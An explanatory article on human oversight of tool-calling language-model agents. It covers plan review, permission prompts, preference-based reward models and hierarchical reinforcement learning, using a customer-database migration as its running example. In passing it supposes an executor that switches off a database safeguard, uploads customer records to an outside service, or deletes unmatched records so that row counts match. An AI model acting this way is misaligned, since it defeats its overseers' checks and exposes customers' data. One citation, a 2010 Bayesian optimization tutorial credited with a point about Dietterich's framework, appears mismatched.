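# Human oversight of language-model agents that plan and call tools

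## How a tool-calling agent works and where a person can intervene

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop with other software that acts on its output, for example by running a command, changing a database or sending an email. A person gives the agent a goal in ordinary language. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, defines an agentic system as one that takes a high-level goal from a person, splits it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and updates its plan, while people check on it much less often than it acts.

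Human oversight of agents is largely a matter of using those few checks well. A person can give high-level feedback about which intermediate results to pursue and in what order, or low-level feedback about the actions that produce each result. People can give both kinds during the model's training or while the agent is working on a real task.

Conventional automation is easier to supervise than an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the path in code, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. Because the model chooses its path during the run, a programmer cannot review that path once beforehand, as they can with a workflow.

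### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model returns either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a request to outside software together with its arguments. Codex's shell tool, for instance, takes a command, a working folder and a time limit. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

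The model emits text requesting a tool call, and the harness decides whether to run it. Because the model can't access files or databases directly, a person can be asked to approve a call before it runs. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, developers can also intercept, modify or block a call at this point. Refusing a call stops that action but doesn't change the model's goal. The model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

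Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, an early and influential design for such agents, wrote the loop down formally. At step t the agent has a context made of everything so far,

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each o is an observation (a tool's output, say) and each a is an action. The agent picks its next action from a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a probability distribution over actions given that context. *ReAct* added a second sort of action, the "thought": a passage of text that changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but stays in the context and shapes later actions. A thought might divide the goal into parts, note progress or revise the approach. Thoughts put some of the agent's high-level decisions into words that a person can read, and Yao and colleagues also proposed letting people edit them to redirect a run. The full sequence of decisions, calls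 and results in one run is its trajectory.

### An example: moving customer records

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in an old database. An employee tells an agent to move the records to a new database and then email the affected customers. The agent can query either database, run shell commands and send email. It might write this plan:

| Subgoal | Some of the tool calls |
|---|---|
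| 1. Back up the old database | `run_shell("pg_dump old_db > backup.sql")` |
| 2. Create matching tables in the new one | `run_sql(new, "CREATE TABLE customers …")` |
| 3. Copy the records | `run_shell("python copy_customers.py")` |
| 4. Check the copy against the original | `run_sql(old, "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers")`, then the same query on `new` |
| 5. List the affected customers | `run_sql(new, "SELECT email FROM customers WHERE …")`, saved as `affected.csv` |
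| 6. Email them | `send_email(recipients="affected.csv", template="notice")` |

A subgoal is an intermediate target that the agent sets for itself on the way to its goal. A plan is an ordered list of subgoals or steps that the agent states before carrying them out. The executor is the part of the agent that turns each item in the plan into tool calls. It may be the same model that wrote the plan.

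Ambiguous or incomplete instructions can cause errors at both levels. "Affected" could mean every customer whose record moved or only those who now have to reset a password, and only the employee knows which. "Copy the records" leaves the executor to decide how to handle a record with a malformed date and whether to keep the field marking customers who asked for no email.

### Deciding step by step or planning first

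An agent need not write such a table at all. It could look at the old database, decide on one call, read the result and decide on the next. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, call this a single-step horizon. With q for the user's request, each action comes from

aₜ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁).

A full-horizon agent instead produces the complete sequence (a₁, …, a_T) from π(q) before seeing any results. The harness then runs the sequence without consulting the model at each step. If something triggers replanning at step k, the agent writes a new plan from π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ), using the same history that a step-by-step agent would have. Otani and colleagues point out that the two designs differ in when they use the results of earlier calls.

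The timing of planning affects what a supervisor can review. The plan-first agent gives the employee a plan to read before it acts, while the step-by-step agent shows at most its latest thought. But if the copying script crashes on a malformed date, the plan-first agent writes a new plan, which the employee won't see unless the harness asks for approval again. If the script finishes but the new database is forty records short, an agent that replans only after outright failures will move on to the emails.

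The plans in this formal account are lists of tool calls. Plans meant for people are usually coarser. In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, a plan is a series of plain-language instructions. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) considered writing the plan as a computer program instead, which would allow more complicated plans, but fewer users could follow them. Products also mix the two designs. Codex, for example, chooses its calls one at a time, but one of its built-in tools updates a written task plan.

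### Where a person can intervene

People can give feedback during training, review the agent's plan, approve individual tool calls, watch the run and interrupt it, or check the work afterwards. They have different information at each point.

In training, a reviewer judges examples of behaviour on prepared tasks, often comparing two side by side. The reviewer knows nothing about this company or its database, so the judgement is less relevant to this case, but it can affect every later run of the model.

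Plan review comes after the employee states the task and before the agent carries it out. The employee sees the six-line plan and can supply knowledge the agent lacks, such as what "affected" was supposed to mean. No one has discovered the malformed dates yet. In Magentic-UI, the user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes by message, and execution starts only when the user accepts the plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar plan mode, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes as moving the user's oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy.

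A person approves a single call through a permission prompt, which asks them to allow or refuse the call before it runs. The prompt typically shows a short description of the action, perhaps with the tool's name and exact arguments, and little else. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, identify the weakness that the prompt shows only the next step, while the evidence needed to judge it is spread across the trajectory. For example, a request to email everyone in `affected.csv` looks correct, but whether the file holds the right people depends on a query that ran one subgoal earlier and on whether the copying before that kept the no-email field.

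Users can avoid reviewing every call by setting standing rules that always allow some actions, always block others and require approval for the rest. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) also describes escalation triggers, which let the agent run freely until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, brings in a person. Of the 21 production systems that Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 15 had approval during the run, 16 had settings that limit what the agent can reach, and 14 had written policies. Wang, Li and Tian note that one coding task can still produce dozens of approval prompts. In Claude Code, an automated check now replaces most of these prompts by default on individual and team plans, as Anthropic announced in August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

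Someone watching the run sees calls and results as they arrive, which gives them context that a single prompt leaves out. Magentic-UI groups the agent's actions under the plan step they belong to, previews its next moves in the web browser, and lets the user pause the run, take over the browser and hand it back. The agent can also stop and ask a question. An employee who is watching at subgoal 4 can notice the missing forty records and pause the run before any email goes out, but only by paying sustained attention and reacting faster than the agent acts.

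After the run, the employee can see nearly everything, including the final message, the files and the trace, which is the record of the run that the software shows to people. By then the backup may restore the records, but nobody can recall the emails. Review after the run suits work that the agent can prepare without committing, such as a proposed change to a program.

### Preference feedback and reward models

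In preference feedback, a reviewer helps train a model by choosing the better of two options. Reviewers could instead score each example out of ten, but people find it hard to use such a scale consistently. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used preference feedback to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called the pair a tie or said they could not compare them. The researchers found that, for some tasks, people gave comparisons more easily than scores.

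No one can compare everything an agent does over thousands of hours of practice. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the human choices to give any piece of behaviour a numerical score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, subgoal 3 could be done in two ways. Option A copies the records in batches and logs every failure, while option B copies them all at once and silently skips the failures. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹·⁵), or about 82%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings,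 where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

The reward model usually starts as a language model that developers alter to output a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, gives the quantity that training makes small for each pair:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is about 0.20 if the reviewer picked A, as the scores predicted, and about 1.70 if the reviewer picked B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other, and reverses their order if the reviewer makes enough similar choices. Once the reward model fits the choices reasonably well, it replaces the reviewer. It scores what the agent does in practice runs, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

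The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 2.0 alone therefore does not indicate whether the behaviour is acceptable. If options A and B both lose the no-email field, the reward model still ranks one above the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen and warns against treating its raw output as an absolute measure of value.

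The formula also relies on assumptions about people, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences never run in a circle, one number captures everything that matters, only the difference in scores counts, and choices are independent and don't depend on who is judging. These assumptions often fail in practice. One reviewer may care most about speed and another about never losing a record, and a single score has to blend the two. Reviewers also sometimes make mistakes even when one option is plainly better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a reviewer answers at random.

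### Why the level of feedback matters

A and B can be two plans, two ways of reaching a subgoal, two tool calls or two entire trajectories. *ToolRM* (2025), for example, uses the same formula for a reward model that scores tool calls. Judgements at different levels take different amounts of work and provide different amounts of information.

To compare two whole runs of the database job, a reviewer has to wait for both to finish, read up to 120 calls with their results, and then make a single choice between the runs. If the reviewer rejects run A because it dropped forty records, that choice also counts against its backup and its well-written email. Christiano and colleagues' method scores a stretch of behaviour by adding up the scores of its steps, so a comparison constrains only the totals, and many ways of dividing the credit among the steps fit the same choice. Automatic rewards for finishing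 a task have the same difficulty. *TRCA* (2026) notes that a final outcome measures the quality of a run as a whole but cannot reliably separate the contributions of individual actions, and *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same problem. More comparisons can gradually show which steps mattered, but they require more reading.

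Judging every call avoids the confusion over credit but creates two other problems. First, sixty judgements at fifteen seconds each take fifteen minutes, for a task that the employee delegated to save time. Second, the right judgement often depends on more than the call itself. Deleting the `customers` table in the new database is sensible if a first attempt at copying has just failed, but disastrous once the company has started using that database. The text of the call is identical in both cases, so the reviewer has to read the history to tell them apart, which makes each judgement even slower.

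Feedback on subgoals falls in between, with six judgements for this job, each covering about ten calls. It helps only under separability, which requires that people can judge subgoals apart from the actions within them without changing which overall behaviour comes out best. This is hard to meet even in the database job, because "email the affected customers" is a good sixth subgoal only if the copying kept the no-email field.

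## What it means to separate subgoals from actions

Hierarchical reinforcement learning studies agents that learn to choose subgoals as well as actions. Researchers in the field ran into the problem of separating the two in the 1990s, while working with mazes and grid worlds. Their models show when a person can judge a subgoal without looking at the actions taken to reach it, and what goes wrong when that isn't possible.

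### The two-level model

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added courses of action that last for many steps, which they called options. An option has three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy that picks actions while it runs, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In one of their examples, opening a door, the option can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends once the door is open.

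For a tool-calling agent, an option is a subgoal together with the executor's way of pursuing it. A high-level policy picks a subgoal, a low-level policy picks tool calls until the subgoal ends, and then the high-level policy picks again. Sutton and colleagues proved that the high-level choices form a semi-Markov decision process, in which one choice can take any number of steps. The proof requires that the reward, end state and duration of an option depend only on the option and the state in which it started.

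Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, give each level its own reward. With o⁻ for the previous subgoal, the two rewards are

r_H(o⁻, s, o) and r_L(s, o, a).

The high-level reward r_H is the expected reward for pursuing subgoal o until it ends, starting in state s and following subgoal o⁻. The low-level reward r_L is the reward for taking action a in state s while pursuing o. In the database job, r_H can be high for emailing customers right after checking the copy and low for emailing them right after copying, without the check. Because r_L depends on the subgoal, it can differ for the same call under different subgoals. Reading every customer's full record is sensible during "copy the records" but excessive during "check the copy", when a count would be enough.

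A single reward r(s, a) does not take the current or previous subgoal as input, and Qian and colleagues proved that it cannot express some rules of this kind. They had a language model write reward functions for an agent in a simulated kitchen, which had to carry apples and eggs to the sink without ever delivering the same kind of item twice in a row. Among the rewards that still let the agent finish the job, 87.5% of the two-level ones made it follow this rule perfectly, and none of the single-level ones did. But r_H includes only one previous subgoal. A rule such as "never copy before there is a backup" works only if the state records whether a backup exists, because another subgoal comes between the backup and the copy.

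Having two rewards lets people judge subgoals and actions separately, but it doesn't make the judgements independent. The subgoal reward, r_H, is defined as the expected reward for pursuing a subgoal, so it depends on how well the low-level policy pursues it.

### The best parts and the best whole

Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, split the worth of a choice into what it earns itself and what it leaves for later. For a task with one layer of subgoals, the equation is

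Q(s, o) = V(o, s) + C(s, o).

V is the reward the agent expects to collect while pursuing o. C, the completion function, is the reward it expects from the rest of the task, and Q is the total. Dietterich's example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that loses 1 point for every action and earns 20 for delivering a passenger. Suppose the passenger is one square away and the destination is seven squares from the passenger. Fetching the passenger takes one move and one pickup, so V = −2. Delivery takes seven moves and a drop-off, so C = 20 − 8 = 12, and Q = −2 + 12 = 10.

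Someone who judges the execution of a subgoal by itself sees only V. Dietterich defines two kinds of optimality, and the difference between them shows what this judgement can miss. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if its behaviour within each subtask is the best for that subtask, given the behaviour of the subtasks below it.

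A robot can perform each subtask perfectly and still take a longer route than necessary. For example, a robot in a small maze starts in the left-hand room and has to reach a goal in the right-hand room, and it loses 1 point for each move. Two doors connect the rooms. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The robot is two moves from getting through the lower door and four from getting through the upper one. If its first subtask is simply to leave the room by either door, the best way to do that is to take the lower door, because it is nearer. The whole route then takes eight moves, while going through the upper door would have taken six.

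Dietterich says nobody had noticed this problem before, because earlier work had used only subtasks with one possible end state. If "leave the room" can end in only one place, the rest of the task starts from there however the robot arrived, so the best way to leave is also best for the whole task. If the room has two doors, the robot's actions inside the subtask also determine where the next subtask begins.

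Dietterich nonetheless built his method to find recursively optimal policies, because they let a learner solve each subtask without regard to its context. The robot can learn once how to leave the room and reuse the skill wherever the goal is. In the taxi problem, a learner without a hierarchy stores 3,000 values. Dietterich's hierarchy needs 14,000 if every subtask keeps track of everything, but only 632 if each subtask ignores what is irrelevant, such as the passenger's destination while the taxi is on its way to the pickup. A person who reviews one subgoal similarly saves effort by leaving most of the trajectory unread.

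### Exporting a database

Suppose the agent copies the customer records in two stages, first exporting them from the old database to a file and later importing the file into the new one. It can export everything as plain text, or it can export each field with its data type, so that the file marks dates as dates and postcodes as text. The plain-text export is faster and produces a simpler, more readable file, but the import software then has to infer each field's type. It may swap the day and month in 03/04 or strip the leading zero from a postcode.

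| Export | Score of the export alone (V) | Score of the later import (C) | Total (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| With data types | 7 | 10 | 17 |

A reviewer who compares only the exports prefers plain text by 2 points, and so picks the option that is worse by 6 points overall. More feedback of the same kind doesn't help, because under the Bradley–Terry model a 2-point gap means reviewers choose plain text about 88% of the time. A reward model trained on thousands of these comparisons would reliably learn the wrong preference. The reviewers are judging the exports correctly, since plain text is the better export if nothing happens to the file afterwards.

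One repair is to change the subgoal from "export the records" to "export the records, types preserved". Plain text then no longer completes the subgoal, and the reviewer chooses among typed exports. If the import scores 10 after any of them, each total is V + 10, so the exports keep the same order and the best one is again part of the best overall plan. A usable condition for separability is therefore that the rest of the task must be worth the same after any way of completing the subgoal that a reviewer would accept.

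*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* describes this move in general terms.

According to that 2010 tutorial, a designer using Dietterich's framework can restore hierarchical optimality where needed by turning the relevant state features into parameters of the subtask. "Types preserved" is such a feature.

Another repair keeps both exports and gives each end state a value. In the maze, scoring the upper door −2 and the lower door −6 makes the robot's local choice the right one. Adding 2 to the plain export and 10 to the typed one would do the same for the exports. Dietterich acknowledges that this is a burden, because whoever sets these values has to guess how well the rest of the task would go from each end state. In practice he used a cruder rule that gave acceptable end states 0 and all others a fixed penalty, such as −100. "Types preserved" is a rule of this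 kind.

To make this repair, the employee writing the subgoal has to know, before the export begins, that an import will follow and will need the types. The no-email field creates a similar link between copying and emailing, and the job's six subgoals form fifteen pairs in which an earlier one might affect a later one. Someone also has to open the file and check that the types are there. The longer subgoal is also less reusable. If the next export is for a colleague who only wants to read it, both formats score 10 points for that purpose and plain text scores higher overall, 19 to 17, but the added condition rules out plain text.

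The employee could instead find the missing condition by trial and error. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guessed values for the end states, solves the task, and revises the guesses based on the result. It converges on the best policy the hierarchy allows, but it has to solve the task repeatedly and isn't always faster than solving it without a hierarchy. For the employee, this means running a trial migration, seeing the import fail, and rewriting the subgoal, which is reasonable on a test database.

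### What separability assumes

The repaired export still depends on assumptions that the table leaves out, and a tool-using agent can break each of them.

The subgoal has to be reachable. A person who ranks a typed export above a plain one is comparing finished exports, but the agent can only attempt one. The export tool may not support types, or someone may refuse the permission prompt. Dietterich's comparison with a maze method by Leslie Kaelbling gives an idea of how much work is saved by assuming that the agent reaches each subgoal. Kaelbling's agent travels from landmark to landmark. If it always reaches the landmark it sets out for, it needs 506 stored values to describe travel between landmarks. Allowing for all the other places where an attempt might end takes 6,600. A six-line plan is similarly short because it leaves out the ways each line could partly succeed. For example, the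 plan doesn't include the state in which an import stops midway and leaves the company with a new database it cannot use.

The end state the reviewer sees has to include everything that matters later. Side effects are the most obvious omission. For example, the executor might switch off a safeguard in the old database to speed up the export and not turn it back on. The exported file would still be correct, so a reviewer who checks only the file would approve it.

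Shared budgets are harder to spot, because no single action looks wrong. Dietterich gave his taxi a fuel tank, with a penalty of 20 points for running dry. The penalty arrives during a drive, and predicting when requires knowing the fuel level, which seems irrelevant to the subtask of driving to a given square. His solution was for the designer to split the reward by hand, so that the driving subtask receives the penalty for each move and the top level receives the penalty for an empty tank. Dietterich found this straightforward in every problem he had studied. An agent's budgets include money, time and the number of requests that a service allows per day. An export that uses up most of the day's requests can produce a flawless file but leave too few requests for the import to finish. Someone has to know that the limit exists before they can assign it to the right level.

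Reviewers can miss a data leak at both levels. Suppose the executor preserves the types by uploading the file to an outside conversion service. The export meets its description and every later subgoal succeeds, but a third party now has the customers' details. Even a reviewer who compares complete migrations by their results will miss the disclosure unless some reward accounts for it.

A language model's context can also carry information from one subgoal to the next. In the proof by Sutton and colleagues, an option's policy may depend on what has happened since the option began, but on earlier events only through the state. A language-model executor often has the whole history of the run in its prompt. Two runs can therefore reach identical databases and still continue differently, because in one of them the model read a misleading comment during the export. The theory holds again if the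 context counts as part of the state, but then the reviewer has to read the context, which judging subgoals was supposed to make unnecessary.

Q is the sum of V and C because the model defines the value of a run as the sum of its rewards, but many jobs are closer to all-or-nothing. If the company can switch databases only when every record is right, five excellent subgoals and one failure may be worth no more than six failures. Dietterich also found that if a subtask's bonus for reaching a good end state enters the totals that higher levels use, it "contaminates" them, and the agent ends up solving a different task. His algorithm therefore keeps two value estimates for each subtask. One includes the bonus and guides actions inside the subtask. The level above uses the other, which leaves the bonus out and counts only the subtask's actual rewards. Scores from separate reward models, such as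 one for exports and one for plans, can't simply be added either, because each has an arbitrary zero point.

The boundary between subgoals and actions has to be clear, and in the export example it depends on how the plan is worded. If the plan lists "export as plain text" and "export with types" as alternative subgoals, the plan's reviewer chooses between them and can think ahead to the import, comparing 11 with 17. If the plan lists only "export the records", the executor chooses, and a reviewer of its actions compares 9 with 7. The formal model doesn't determine which boundary is right, because Sutton and colleagues treat a single action as an option that lasts one step.

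It also has to be clear when a subgoal is finished. Dietterich reports that this is easy to get wrong. In the two-room maze, suppose the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right-hand room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares, the nearest way to finish is to go back through a door, so the robot moves back and forth between the rooms forever. In another maze, a subtask for leaving a hallway had to require the robot to end at a different intersection from the one where it entered. Otherwise the robot would have learned to take one step back, because that was the easiest way to finish. An agent told to work until the row counts match could likewise delete the forty unmatched records from the old database.

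### When the executor improves

People who judge subgoals also assume that the executor stays the same. Dietterich's proof that each subtask is a well-defined decision problem relies on the subtasks below it following fixed policies. While those policies are still changing, the same subgoal leads to different results at different times, so its value changes even though the task has not changed. This is called non-stationarity.

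Suppose the executor completes a typed export with probability p, and the whole job then scores 17. When it fails, it leaves a damaged file that someone has to clean up, and the job scores 4. The plain export always works and leads to 11. Choosing the typed export is worth

17p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 13p,

which exceeds 11 only if p is above 7/13, or about 54%. With an executor that succeeds 40% of the time, the typed export is worth 9.2, and a well-informed reviewer should prefer plain text. After more training the executor succeeds 90% of the time, the typed export is worth 15.7, and the reviewer's earlier answer is wrong. A reward model fitted to both sets of answers would average two correct judgements about two different executors.

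This can happen even if the executor doesn't improve. Dietterich points out that a subtask can have several equally good policies that leave the world in different states, so swapping one for another changes the problem at the level above. For example, two versions of a model could score the same on exports but save the file in different places. Dietterich's remedy was to break ties in a fixed order, which works for a table of values but has no obvious counterpart for a language model.

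The usual way to limit the problem is to settle the lower level first. Dietterich's convergence proof starts with single actions and works upwards, treating each level as settled before moving to the next. Qian and colleagues train their policies in the same order. They train the low-level policies, discard those that complete too few subgoals, and then train the high-level policy on top of the rest. As a result, the high-level judgements are valid for one particular executor. When a company replaces the model behind its agent, judgements about which subgoals are worth attempting need checking again, even if every score for individual actions has gone up.

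### Tasks that do not divide cleanly

A more basic objection is that many real tasks can't be divided well into subgoals. In their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write that hierarchical methods rest on the assumption that tasks break down naturally, and that a poorly matched division can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. In their example, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to relearn the motor control, but the skill may fail on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

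Even a sensible division into subgoals can make an agent less efficient. Sutton and colleagues had a simulated agent cross a space by way of landmarks, with a fixed controller for reaching each one. The best route through the landmarks took 600 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route. Choosing landmarks better could not close that gap, because the agent had to reach each landmark before heading for the next. When they let the agent abandon a landmark as soon as another looked more valuable, it took 474 steps. They also proved that such interruptions never lower the expected reward, provided the agent has correct values for the whole task. But a reviewer who checked off landmarks would mark the faster run down for missing them, and an agent that abandoned subgoals in an approved plan would be departing from that plan.

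People also change their minds. In one of Dietterich's experiments, the passenger picks a new destination 30% of the time, just after the taxi sets off. The best hierarchical policy responds slowly to the change because it finishes each subtask it starts. But the hierarchical learner reached its best level after about 40,000 steps, while a learner without a hierarchy took roughly twice as long to reach that level and then surpassed it.

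That result suggests a reply to the objection, which is that separability may only need to hold approximately. Suppose that, across all the acceptable ways of completing a subgoal, the value of the rest of the task varies by at most ε. Let x be the way that scores best locally and y the way that is best overall. Since V(x) is at least V(y),

Q(y) − Q(x) = [V(y) − V(x)] + [C(y) − C(x)] ≤ ε.

Judging the subgoal by itself therefore loses at most ε, and at most 6ε over a job with six subgoals, if the other assumptions hold. For the original export, ε is 10 − 2 = 8 and the actual loss was 6. If "types preserved" lowers ε to half a point for that subgoal, a reviewer can safely ignore the import.

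Experiments in mazes support the reply. In Kaelbling's maze, Dietterich's hierarchical learner converged about three times as fast as one without a hierarchy. Once it could interrupt its subtasks, its final routes were only about one move longer on average. But a wrong turn in a maze adds only a few moves, and the learner received exact numerical rewards. Errors in a tool-using job vary much more in severity. Exporting to a scratch folder has a small ε, because the agent can repeat the export. Importing into a live database has a large ε, though a tested backup reduces it to the time needed to restore the data and repeat the import. Nothing comparable reduces ε for the emails, so the employee has to check the recipient list against the earlier copying before the emails go out.

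## What feedback at each level can and cannot teach

When people can judge subgoals and actions separately, the two kinds of judgement teach an agent different things. An agent can learn from feedback on its actions how to carry out a subgoal well, yet still be unable to tell whether the subgoal was worth pursuing. Theorists have worked out when this happens and how many judgements of each kind an agent needs.

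### Judging a long task in pieces

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed hierarchy as one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when nobody has time to evaluate its work properly. Its example was an office-cleaning robot. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody will do that for every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. The paper suggested a top-level agent that makes a few abstract decisions and delegates each one to a sub-agent, which receives an artificial reward for carrying it out. The top-level agent might then learn from very sparse rewards, because it wouldn't have to learn the details.

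Sub-agents might act in ways that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent might not serve its user's real goals. Delegation can therefore recreate the oversight problem one level down.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) split the oversight of a real task, summarising novels, into small tasks. Reviewers took more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book, and reading and summarising one took over 50 times as long as a small task. Software cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until it had a single summary of the book. Reviewers compared pairs of summaries, and their choices were used to train a reward model. The reviewers judged each summary only against the text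 it summarised, which above the lowest level was made up of other summaries. The reward for one summary never counted towards another.

The researchers tested their models on 40 popular books from 2020, and people who had read the books rated the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score some human-written summaries also received, but its average was well below the human average. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries from any single step, because mistakes accumulated from step to step. Training on every level worked no better than training on one small group of passages and the summary that combined them.

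For example, a model summarized a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage", but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. A reviewer comparing the summary with the passage alone would have little reason to object, and a reviewer one level up would see only the summary. Wu and colleagues thought that letting reviewers consult the original text might have helped, but their models could read only short texts, and the change would have made the reviewers' job harder.

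### Correcting the subgoal before the actions

An expert can save effort by choosing which parts of a failed run to focus on. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) studies imitation learning, in which an expert supplies the right choice instead of a reward. The agent first attempts the whole task, and the expert does nothing more if it succeeds. If it fails, the expert names the right subgoal at each point where the agent chose one. The expert then checks in order whether the agent accomplished each subgoal, and stops at the first problem. If the agent chose the right subgoal but failed to accomplish it, the expert labels the right action at every step of that attempt. If the agent chose the wrong subgoal, the expert ignores the actions.

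If the agent in the database job emails customers before checking the copy, the employee corrects the order of the steps and doesn't assess how well the agent compiled the recipient list.

The saving follows from counting labels. Let a run have H_HI subgoals with H_LO actions each, let one label cost 1 unit, and let checking whether the agent accomplished a subgoal cost c units. An expert who ignores the hierarchy labels every action in a failed run, at a cost of H_HI × H_LO. An expert who uses it pays H_HI to label the subgoals, at most c × H_HI to check them, and at most H_LO to label the actions within one subgoal. The ratio of the two costs is

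(H_HI + c·H_HI + H_LO) / (H_HI × H_LO).

If checks take negligible effort, this ratio becomes (H_HI + H_LO) / (H_HI × H_LO). For 10 subgoals of 20 actions each, that is 30/200, or 0.15. Counting each check as 1 unit of effort raises it to 0.20.

This is the effort for one failed run, so the comparison also depends on how many failures each method needs. Le and colleagues bounded that number for a simple learner that keeps every candidate policy consistent with the labels so far and follows the majority. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the candidates, so a learner that starts with 1,024 can make at most 10 mistakes if one candidate matches the expert. Their bound on failures is no higher with the hierarchy than without it. Both methods also require checking whether each run succeeded, which the ratio leaves out.

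The saving disappears if checking a subgoal takes too much work. At c = 17 in the same example, the two methods take the same effort. If a check means reading all 20 actions, so that c = 20, the hierarchical method takes 15% more. Le and colleagues assume that the expert can look at the final state, for example to see whether a robot has reached the elevator. Counting the rows in a copied table is such a check. Checking that the executor switched a safeguard back on, or didn't upload the records to an outside service, requires reading what it did. The labelling ratio therefore depends on the same assumption as separability, that the end state shows everything that matters.

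The method reached nearly 100% success in mazes of 16 rooms within 1,000 attempts, using a fraction of the action labels that a non-hierarchical learner needed. It used most of them early on and later needed mainly subgoal labels. In a variant tested on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first room takes more than 200 actions to complete, the expert supplied only subgoals, such as getting the key, and the agent learned the actions by trial and error, guided by rewards. It mastered the first three of four subgoals in 81 of 100 trials, but in almost half of the trials it didn't finish learning the fourth in the time allowed. A comparison agent that had to learn which subgoals to choose never mastered even the second, partly because it collected experience on unhelpful subgoals.

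Software did most of the expert's work in these tests. A solver computed the correct labels for the mazes, and a program detected completed subgoals in the game by counting changed pixels. The results therefore show how many labels the methods need, but not how long people would take to provide them or how often people would make mistakes.

### When people can judge only short stretches

Le and colleagues' expert knows the right subgoal and the right action, but many reviewers can say only which of two attempts is better. A survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, treats preferences and high-level goals as separate forms of human guidance. Yan and Lipton (2024) combined them in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studying what an agent can learn when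 people judge both subgoals and actions, first with numerical scores and then with preferences.

Yan and Lipton's agent pursues H_h subgoals in a run and takes H_l actions for each. A person can reliably judge a trajectory only if it is no longer than the larger of these two numbers. With 10 subgoals of 20 actions each, the reviewer can assess the plan of 10 subgoals or the 20 actions within one subgoal, but not all 200 actions at once. Yan and Lipton compare this to marking an essay's outline and each of its arguments separately. In general, two levels let someone who can follow n steps supervise a run of up to n² steps.

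The theory assumes a goal function, fixed in advance, that maps each subgoal to one exact end state. It also assumes reachability, meaning that for every subgoal, some way of acting reaches this state with certainty. The agent aims for the best behaviour that works through these subgoals, which may be worse than the best behaviour overall.

People score each action from 0 to 1, so a run of 200 actions can earn at most 200 points. The executor's reward then includes a large bonus, κ, if its last action in the subgoal leaves it in the right end state:

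executor's reward = r(s, a) + κ × [1 if the subgoal ends in its goal state, otherwise 0], with κ = max(2·H_h·H_l, C).

C is large enough that the best policy under this reward always reaches the goal. In the example, κ is at least 400.

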